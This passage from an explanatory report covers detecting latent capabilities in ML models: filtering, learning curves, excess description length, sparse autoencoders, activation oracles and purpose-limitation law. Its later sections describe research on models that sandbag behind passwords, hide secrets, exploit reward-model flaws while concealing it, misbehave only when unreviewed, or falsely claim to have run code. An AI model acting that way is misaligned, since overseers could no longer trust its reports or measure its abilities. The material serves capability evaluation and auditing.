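Filtering sets the stronger model back further, as it did with medical text and viral proteins. A 1% leak raises the odds by about 70% in the stronger model and 7% in the weaker one. The formula predicted results well for replies to check and, in a 7-billion-parameter language model, for the capitals of countries. For other skills, the formula needed parameters fitted to the results, so these percentages don't apply to filtering in general.

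The filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subject as they improved, but they needed less data to learn it once training on it began. A model can therefore score poorly on an excluded subject and still have a strong latent capability in it.

The remaining data helps more when it closely resembles what the developer removed. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of virus, the 650-million-parameter model lost ability mostly on those families. Wei and colleagues found that further training on some viruses helped Evo 2 predict the sequences of close relatives much more than those of distant ones.

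O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, and less well for general tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as producing toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. They tested another team's models and found that removing harmful content from the training data did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour.

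## How can evaluators tell bringing out a capability from teaching it?

Fine-tuning on enough examples can give almost any network almost any skill that networks of its kind can learn. Protein models trained without viral data, for example, recovered almost all their lost ability once researchers trained them on viral proteins. So a network that does well after fine-tuning may have already had the capability or learned it entirely from the new examples. To tell which, an evaluator has to measure how much the fine-tuning supplied and compare that with what a network without the capability would need.

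### Comparing learning curves

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays has a latent ability to tell patients over 65 from younger ones. The evaluator takes three networks of the same design: the disease network, an untrained network, and one trained only on everyday photographs. They draw labelled training sets, each containing the one before, and fine-tune a fresh copy of each network on each set. They test every copy on the same unseen patients. The accuracies in this table are invented.

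| Labelled X-rays | Disease network | Photograph network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 69% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All three networks reach 90% with the largest set of X-rays, so an evaluator who used only that set would find no difference between them. But the disease network needs a hundredth as many X-rays as the photograph network to reach 80%, 88% or 90%, which is strong evidence of a latent capability. The untrained network needs 100,000 X-rays to reach 80%, ten times as many as the photograph network, so some of the disease network's advantage over the untrained network comes simply from having learned to process images.

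Comparing accuracy at a fixed number of examples, as Song and Shmatikov did with re-purposed classifiers, can hide a large head start. With 100,000 X-rays, the disease network in the table is only two points ahead of the photograph network.

The comparison is fair only if the evaluator tunes the training settings separately for each network, since a badly chosen learning rate can make any network look slow. Results from small sets also depend on which examples they contain, so the evaluator should repeat the test with different samples. The disease network might also learn any new rule about X-rays quickly, even one unrelated to age. Marosi and Antal used their scrambled chess rule to check for this.

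*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting held-out text. The 29 solutions therefore can't have contained everything a model needs to reason well. But larger models may learn more from the same examples, so the experiment would be more convincing if it also compared how quickly the three models learned something new to all of them.

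### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure what training supplies in bits. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L.

Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓᵢ is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i before training on it. The sum is therefore the length of the message in online coding. L is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples, in bits, so n·L is the number of bits needed to send n new labels using that model. The difference measures how much the model learned from the training data that also helps it predict new data.

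For example, 1,000 labels chosen by coin flips take about 1,000 bits to send. A model can memorise them, but encoding each new coin flip still takes at least 1 bit, so the EDL is about zero. Description length alone would not distinguish this noise from a useful lesson that also takes 1,000 bits.

One of the paper's toy models shows what teaching looks like. Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated facts, each equally likely to come up. An example takes 1 bit to send if the model hasn't seen that fact before and no bits if it has. After n examples, the expected share of facts still unseen is about e^(−n/100), which is also the model's loss on new examples. The expected number of bits sent so far is about 100(1 − e^(−n/100)).

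| Examples | Bits to send the labels | n·L | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 30.3 | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 26.4 | 0.26 |
| 180 | 83.5 | 29.8 | 53.7 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 95.0 | 14.9 | 80.1 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

EDL per example rises at first because ten examples teach the model almost nothing. It peaks at about 180 examples, when the model has seen most of the facts, then falls because further examples mostly repeat them.

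Now suppose another model already has all 100 facts stored but lacks the information that the task requires them. The first example supplies that information and adds 1 bit to EDL, and later examples add nothing. EDL therefore stays at 1 bit however large the training set is, so EDL per example falls from the start. Both models end up performing the task perfectly, but the first had to learn 100 bits from training and the second only 1.

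Generalising from such cases, Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to produce a small EDL relative to the improvement, with EDL per example falling steadily. They expect teaching to produce a large EDL, and EDL per example may rise before it falls. They warn that learning an answer format, such as starting with "The answer is", can distort the early part of the curve, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

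The shape of the curve can also mislead when a model has to learn just one new fact. A single example is enough, so EDL per example falls from the start even though training is teaching the model. Total EDL is better evidence, provided the evaluator compares it with the total for an untrained or unrelated network.

They prove several properties of EDL:

- It is never negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data.
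- On average, the final model's loss equals the average loss during training minus EDL per example. In the table, at 180 examples, this is 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 bits, apart from rounding.
- It is never larger on average than surplus description length, an older measure that subtracts the lowest loss any model of that kind could reach. If training approaches that lowest loss as the data grows, the difference per example shrinks to zero.

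The older measure is hard to use because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. EDL needs only the training record and a test set, but it depends on the training method, so evaluators have to use the same method for every model they compare.

The paper wrongly states that a label with little uncertainty of its own can carry, on average, much more information than that about which rule governs the data. The mutual information between two quantities can't exceed the uncertainty in either, so a yes-or-no label can provide at most 1 bit on average. Suppose eight rules are equally likely and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" would identify the rule and provide 3 bits, but it comes up only one time in eight. A "no" provides about 0.2 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. One lucky example can still improve every later prediction.

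### How little information real models need

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks. EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

In their most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in operator notation. This reduced the information the model needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed its curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. Because the researchers had taught the model the skill themselves, they knew which pattern to expect.

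*Bits That Count* uses the same measure and extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

Evaluators can also limit how much of the model training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes fine-tuning only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes 4 bytes, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes. That is too little to hold much knowledge of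 a subject, so most of the knowledge the tuned model used must already have been in the other parameters.

### The shortest program that does the job

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the question in terms of computer programs. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. In symbols, this is C(T, δ) for task T and score δ, and C(T, δ | θ) if the program may also use a model with weights θ. The difference,

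C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ),

is the amount of information that the model contains about doing the task at that level.

Measuring program length in bits puts prompts and training on the same scale, because a program can contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a list of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, and their figures are upper limits on the shortest length.

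On a test of school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to 72.2%. Without help, the models tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached at most 1.1% when starting from random weights. After pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, it reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 million bits. After the developer's later training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. That later training had included the training problems for this test, which may explain some of the reduction in the program length needed.

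The comparison with random weights shows that pretraining contributed a lot. But the researchers can't calculate how much information the model contains, because they have no good estimate of the shortest program that works without any model.

Program length also doesn't include the effort of finding the program. Producing some of the short programs required searching through many settings and using large training sets. A capability can therefore take very few bits to bring out and still be hard for an evaluator to find.

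### Models trained to hide a skill

A password is an extreme example of something short that is hard to find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. Because they knew the skill was there, they could attribute any failure to recover it to the method.

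Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full answer is more informative and harder to memorise than a single letter. This is consistent with description length, since a choice among four options can supply at most 2 bits on average.

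Three of their results are particularly good evidence that fine-tuning was bringing out skills rather than teaching them:

- A model locked on both coding and maths recovered both skills after training on examples of only one.
- Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, became better than Llama 7B, so they can't have learned all of their skill by copying it.
- Training on answers from the very weak model that the locked models had learned to imitate slightly improved two of the four tasks.

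Fine-tuning on examples from Llama 7B often left performance well below what the password produced. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, even good examples left a gap, probably because the models could not imitate them well. Reinforcement learning worked on some tasks but did poorly on maths when the imitated model was so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

These experiments show that prompting can greatly underestimate a model's ability. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a 1-billion-parameter model. But the researchers chose the size of this gap, so it isn't an estimate of how much prompting underestimates ordinary models.

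Ordinary hidden skills may also be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. To test whether it mattered that the lock was added late, they trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked afterwards, but still not many.

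In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more ways of unlocking such models. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt did fairly well, as did prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it). Steering the model's internal numbers was ineffective. Prompting is still convenient because, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes, developers can use one model to evaluate many capabilities, whereas fine-tuning targets a particular task.

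*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or their reasoning about the situation. Researchers still use password-locked models, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version trained to have different internal representations when the password is absent, to make it harder to unlock. Its method compares a model's internal workings when the model hides a skill with those when it shows the skill. Since a real evaluator wouldn't have the password, the researchers used prefilling to bring out some of the skill for comparison.

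### Image generators with hidden capabilities

A capability can also stay hidden without anyone intending it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data, and used a classifier to check the size and colour of the results.

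With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs learned to produce small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The researchers then tried either strengthening the part of the model's internal numbers that represents "blue" or asking for a stronger blue than the one used in training. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

These interventions failed on the same models earlier in training, so they can't have been enough to produce the ability on their own. By about 6,000 steps, the models must have learned to vary size and colour separately, but they still hadn't learned to connect the ordinary prompt to that ability. When Park and colleagues moved the part that processes prompts from a finished model into earlier versions of the same model, ordinary prompts started working at about the same point in training as the interventions.

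Ordinary prompts therefore missed the capability for about 2,000 steps in the successful runs and for the whole of training in the others. A test on photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. Even after 2 million training steps, the generator had not learned to respond correctly to prompts for women with hats, but changing its internal numbers produced such pictures after roughly 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from artificial images with very simple combinations of features.

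### When a model knows the parts but has never combined them

The generator needed no further training to combine "small" with "blue", although nobody had trained it to do so, so it seems fair to call that a latent capability. It is less clear whether the same is true of the language model that learned multiplication first, because it still needed some training on the later task, though much less. A model that knew a little more would have needed even less, so there is no natural point at which teaching becomes elicitation.

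The answer also depends on the score required. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2% on school maths with a 4,358-bit program, but reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. The same skill could count as latent at the lower score and taught at the higher one. The researchers found no principled cut-off and report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

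A prompt can teach a capability as well as bring one out. Greenblatt and colleagues contrast asking a model to translate French like a professional with giving it a French dictionary. They count the first as a fair test of what the model can do, but not the second, because the dictionary supplies the capability. A prompt with a few worked examples falls somewhere in between.

A skill with many steps can be much easier to bring out if someone can demonstrate it. Suppose a model can reliably carry out ten steps but has never put them in the one order that solves a problem. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so specifying the right one takes only 22 bits. A single demonstration can bring out the skill, but without one, finding the order might take millions of attempts, unless the model tends to try sensible orders first or partial successes show which steps are right. The difficulty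 of finding the right order also makes failed practice hard to interpret. LittleLearner improved little beyond elementary maths through reinforcement learning, which could mean that it lacked the necessary parts or that it never found the right way to combine them.

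## How should an evaluator test a claim that a model is limited to its purpose?

An evaluator can't test the claim "this model only classifies gender" as it stands, because enough fine-tuning would prove it false of almost any network. A testable version has to specify which capability it rules out, what access someone has to the model, how many labelled examples and how much computing they can use, what baseline their score is compared with, and how far above that baseline they must score for the claim to fail.

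For the face classifier, a developer might make either of these claims:

- Privacy: someone who sees the representation of a new face, and has 9,000 other faces with race labels and a day of computing on one machine, can't predict race more than 5 points better than by always guessing the most common one.
- Head start: someone who fine-tunes the network on up to 2,000 faces with race labels gains no more than 5 points over a new network trained on the same faces.

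"Limited to gender" could mean either the privacy claim or the head-start claim. Song and Shmatikov's results contradict the privacy claim, since their probe beat guessing by almost 20 points. The results are consistent with the head-start claim, because the largest gain measured for race was 4.72 points, but a single measurement so close to the limit doesn't establish it.

The baseline depends on the concern. For privacy, it is the best guess someone could make without the representation, using other available information, including the model's ordinary output. For a claim about what the original training contributed, it is a network without that training. The margin should depend on how much harm a given accuracy could do. The evaluator should fix all of these choices, including the probe, before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer could choose a weak probe or a generous margin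 afterwards.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | Tests it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Prompting, with or without worked examples | Anything the model represents but doesn't report |
| Scores for each answer | Checking whether scores vary with a property when answers don't | Information that doesn't affect the scores |
| Representations | Probes and comparisons between groups | Other layers, and what fine-tuning would bring out |
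| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Learning curves | Where the information is, and whether the model uses it |
| Weights | All of these at any layer, plus deleting or swapping information | What was in the training data |
| Training data | Searching for material that a filter should have removed | What the model learned from the rest |

A model's scores for the possible answers can reveal much more than the answer it gives. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could tell when another model was flattering its user. Its accuracy was 50% because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But ranking the cases by the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

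An evaluator can train a probe without access to the model's weights. Song and Shmatikov's inference test needs only a way to run the encoder on labelled examples, while their re-purposing test needs access to the encoder's layers. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 20 methods for detecting demographic and other unwanted signals in medical images. Thirteen need only the representations. The other seven need the model's internals, examples of a concept chosen by the user, or an additional trained model.

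The evaluator needs at least as much access as the people the claim covers. If a developer publishes the weights, an evaluator who tests only the model's answers learns little about what others could do with it. Testing with access to private weights may overstate what an ordinary user could do, but it is still useful for judging what someone who stole the weights could do.

### How many cases a test needs

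Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time and a probe's true accuracy is p. The evaluator wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the probe is guessing, and detects the leak 80% of the time if it isn't. The number of independent test cases needed is about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, which lies below them 95% and 80% of the time.

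| Probe's true accuracy | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A test with 150 cases would fail to distinguish a probe with 52% accuracy from chance almost nine times out of ten, so "no significant leakage" in a small test is very weak evidence that nothing leaks. An upper limit on the probe's accuracy is more informative. If a probe scores exactly 50% on 150 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 57% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). With the same score on 3,900 cases, the limit is 51.3%, which would support a claim that this probe's accuracy is below 52%.

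These figures assume independent cases, and several X-rays of one patient are not independent. If each patient contributes m images and the probe's errors on two images of the same patient have correlation ρ, then n images are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases. With ten images from each of 390 patients and ρ = 0.5, the 3,900 images are equivalent to about 710 independent cases.

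A narrow interval applies only to the probe that the evaluator tested. More X-rays make the estimate for a linear probe more precise, but a neural network might still succeed where the linear probe failed, as one did for patients' sex in Kim and colleagues' chest X-rays. An evaluator should therefore report an upper limit for each of several kinds of probe and state which kinds the claim covers.

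### Small leaks can add up

After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg's fresh probe predicted the race label of a tweet's author with 56% accuracy. That is enough to infer the label fairly reliably from many tweets by the same author. Someone with 101 tweets can classify each one and take the majority, which has about an 89% chance of being right if the errors are independent.

Real messages usually fall short of this because the probe's errors on them aren't independent. People repeat themselves, and a conversation about one subject can mislead a probe in the same way throughout. Suppose the messages come from 11 equally long conversations, and the probe is either right about every message in a conversation or wrong about every one. The majority is then right only 66% of the time, the same as with 11 independent messages.

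A probe may also work better for some authors than others. Suppose its accuracy is 66% for half the authors and 46% for the rest, so the average is still 56%. If each author has 101 messages and the errors for any one author are independent, the majority vote is right for almost everyone in the easier half but only 21% of the harder half, or about 60% of authors overall. With many more messages, overall accuracy falls towards 50%, because the vote becomes wrong for almost everyone in the harder half.

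Someone trying to infer race can do better than counting votes, for example by training a new probe on authors' whole histories. The evaluator should also train such a probe and test it on authors who were not in the training data. Each author then counts as one independent case, so detecting a small leak may require thousands of authors.

### Looking for capabilities nobody listed

All of these tests start from a named capability. An evaluator can search more widely by freezing the encoder and training probes for many properties. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled for language models, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy.

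A large battery of tests is likely to produce false alarms by chance. If a model had none of the 113 capabilities and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, five or six tests would give false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the evaluator can set the rate for each test to 5% divided by 113. Detecting 52% accuracy then takes about 10,800 cases per task instead of 3,900. Even a large battery tests only the capabilities its designers thought of, although success on many unrelated tasks would suggest that the representation is useful for others too.

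Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

The directions d are the same for every input, and most of the numbers z are zero for any one input. A common training method minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which keeps most of them at zero. To find out what a direction represents, a person or another AI model reads the inputs for which its z is largest. For example, one direction in a language model responded to text about the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

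In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's latent activations did no better than probes trained on the original representations. Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse for detecting a known concept, but argue that they are especially useful for finding unknown ones. Using probes for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for unknown ones seems reasonable, provided that the autoencoder's list of directions is fairly complete.

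Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how completely sparse autoencoders recover features, using artificial representations made from 3,200 known features. Some features appeared in about one example in 16, and others in one in 300,000. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the representations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a serious weakness when testing whether a model is limited to its purpose, because a capability the model doesn't normally use may rarely show up in ordinary data.

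Sparse autoencoders can also produce false alarms. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions that were partly fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. On real language models, these versions scored 0.87 for how well their directions could be described in words, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The versions that only had to stay close to random values could still learn a good deal, which weakens this evidence against sparse autoencoders.

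In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. A direction with a clear description may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. An evaluator who finds a direction for a patient's race, for example, should treat it as a hypothesis and test it with an ordinary probe on new data.

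### Models that describe another model's activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, called oracles, to answer questions about other models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally. The evaluator runs the model under investigation on some text, inserts its activations into the oracle's input in place of words, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including some where the oracle had to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations.

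The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. For models that hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that used only the models' outputs did at least as well as the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

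Oracles often invent details, and they can guess an answer by inferring the original text. Bauer and colleagues reduced false answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. On the secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept answers for only 19.4% of the items. For every 100 items, an evaluator would therefore keep about 18 correct answers and discard about 28 others that were also correct. Asking an oracle for its confidence doesn't seem to be a good substitute. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its activations.

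An evaluator has to ask an oracle a question, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need one. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

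The researchers tried this on a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent given the descriptions could identify the motive without seeing the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They showed individual habits, like the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

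The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer also missed the connecting idea. The describing model was a further-trained copy of the model under investigation, so some of its descriptions may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. The descriptions are still useful for an audit, because either way the model under investigation had learned about the flaws.

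False claims are very common in these descriptions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four publicly released systems against the text the models had been given. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because a description can correctly report something the model represented internally that was not in the text. But many were plainly wrong, such as invented names. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported or contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

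Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. In an extreme case from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a system that started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as normal systems did, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across many words of the text and confirming them by other methods. They also measured how often descriptions suggested that a model suspected it was being tested, flagging a session if any of 50 descriptions mentioned testing. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, where the model should rarely suspect a test, and both were conversations about designing tests. That is encouraging, but with so few sessions the true rate could be anywhere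 from about 0.5% to 14%. The rate also depends on how many descriptions the evaluator reads. If each of the 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of sessions would be flagged.

### Fine-tuning only some of the parameters

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for behaviour that a model shows only in circumstances the evaluator can't guess. The researchers fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training change only a random share of the adjustable parameters, typically 3% to 25%. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by its score when training can change all of those parameters. If the model already has the tendency, changing a few parameters should be enough to bring it out. They use other models, or other behaviours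 in the same model, as controls.

An earlier search through many prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, sometimes claims to have run code it didn't run. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour using 5% of the parameters. The model recovered 64% of the full score for false claims about code, and 0% for each of the other two behaviours.

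The researchers also trained five smaller models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished all five. When the researchers compared behaviours within each model instead of using the controls, the method worked for four. None of the models learned the fifth behaviour, which was leaving a task unfinished, well enough with so few parameters.

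Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The best share of parameters varied between experiments, so an evaluator who tries eight shares and reports the largest difference will sometimes report a difference that arose by chance. Running the whole procedure on many models known not to have the behaviour would show how often this happens.

The method also measures a model's tendency to do something it can already do, rather than its ability to do it. It needs examples, so it can't discover a behaviour that nobody has thought of. But in tests on seven models built by other researchers, the examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation stood out when the examples were about dismissing safety checks and releasing AI quickly. A small set of examples might therefore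 cover a wider range of behaviours, although nobody has yet measured how closely the examples must resemble the hidden behaviour.

### When detectors disagree

An evaluator who runs many detectors must decide what to do when only some raise an alarm. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 of their toolkit's detectors on artificial representations with no information about the demographic group, and three raised a false alarm every time. These three test for a main direction of difference between groups, for small sets of features that are enough to make a prediction, and for unequal rates of positive predictions.

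A fourth detector, based on frequency patterns, always raised an alarm when representations had 512 numbers, the largest size tested. A fifth, which measures the geometry of the groups, always raised one when they had 256 or more. Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree produced no false alarms on the same artificial data.

They then ran 13 detectors on representations of real chest X-rays from two collections.

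| Collection and attribute | Detectors raising an alarm (of 13) | Without the three that always do (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| CheXpert, age and race | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and race | 5 | 2 |

None of the MIMIC-CXR results reaches seven detectors. For age and race, removing the three unreliable detectors leaves two. The frequency detector was among those that most often raised an alarm on X-rays, and some of these representations had 768 numbers, more than the size at which it always raised an alarm on empty data. If it was one of the two, discounting it leaves only the detector that groups similar patients and checks whether the groups differ.

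The linear probes detected sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the representations store race less linearly, so different detectors reveal different kinds of encoding. That may be right, and other studies have decoded race from chest X-ray models. But the detectors could also disagree because some raise alarms too easily and others use thresholds that are too strict. Within each model, the detectors gave exactly the same pattern of alarms for age as for race, which the researchers attribute to reducing each result to yes or no.

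Counting detectors has the same weakness as counting messages, because detectors that analyse the same patients can make the same mistakes. It is better to check each detector separately. The evaluator can repeatedly shuffle the race labels among the patients and rerun the detector. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the representations, so an alarm on the real labels is informative only if the detector rarely raises one on shuffled labels. The evaluator should also add a signal of known size and check that the detector finds it, because the absence of an alarm is uninformative if the detector would miss a real signal.

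### Rules based on a stated purpose

Article 5 of the EU's GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Article 6 lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible, including its link to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is, and the possible consequences for people.

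The EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets out this purpose in the system's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

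Neither law defines purpose by what a model has learned. A gender classifier's intended purpose is still to classify gender, even if someone can easily read race from its representations. Song and Shmatikov argue that learning itself can't be a regulated purpose because nobody can list everything a model has learned. They add that deleting the original training data doesn't solve the problem, since someone can still re-purpose the model.

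An evaluator cannot make a complete list of properties to test for. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 photographs into two groups, and each is a yes-or-no property that a probe might read. Nearly all are meaningless, but no evaluator can identify in advance every one that will matter to somebody. An evaluator can still test for race, identity or any other property that someone names.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should govern how people apply models, while accepting that models may still recognise sensitive attributes. Much of European law already works this way. If a company collects photographs of faces to count men and women and later uses them to infer race, it is processing personal data for a new purpose, whether or not anyone knew that its gender classifier could help infer race. The AI Act also bans, with some exceptions, systems that use biometric data to infer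 an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. That ban depends on what a system does, so it would apply to a gender classifier re-purposed to infer race, whatever its developer intended.

Rules about how a model is used work less well when nobody can see the use or reach the user. Someone who downloads a model's weights can train a race probe in private, possibly in another country. In such cases, what the model makes possible matters more, even before anyone misuses it.

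Test results can help show whether a misuse was legally foreseeable. If 400 labelled faces are enough to turn a gender classifier into a good race classifier, its provider would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. The classifier adds little to the risk if the change takes a million faces and a new network trained on the same faces would do as well. The AI Act doesn't say how much data is too little or too much, so the provider has to judge how much access and data a foreseeable misuser would have, and how much effort they could make.
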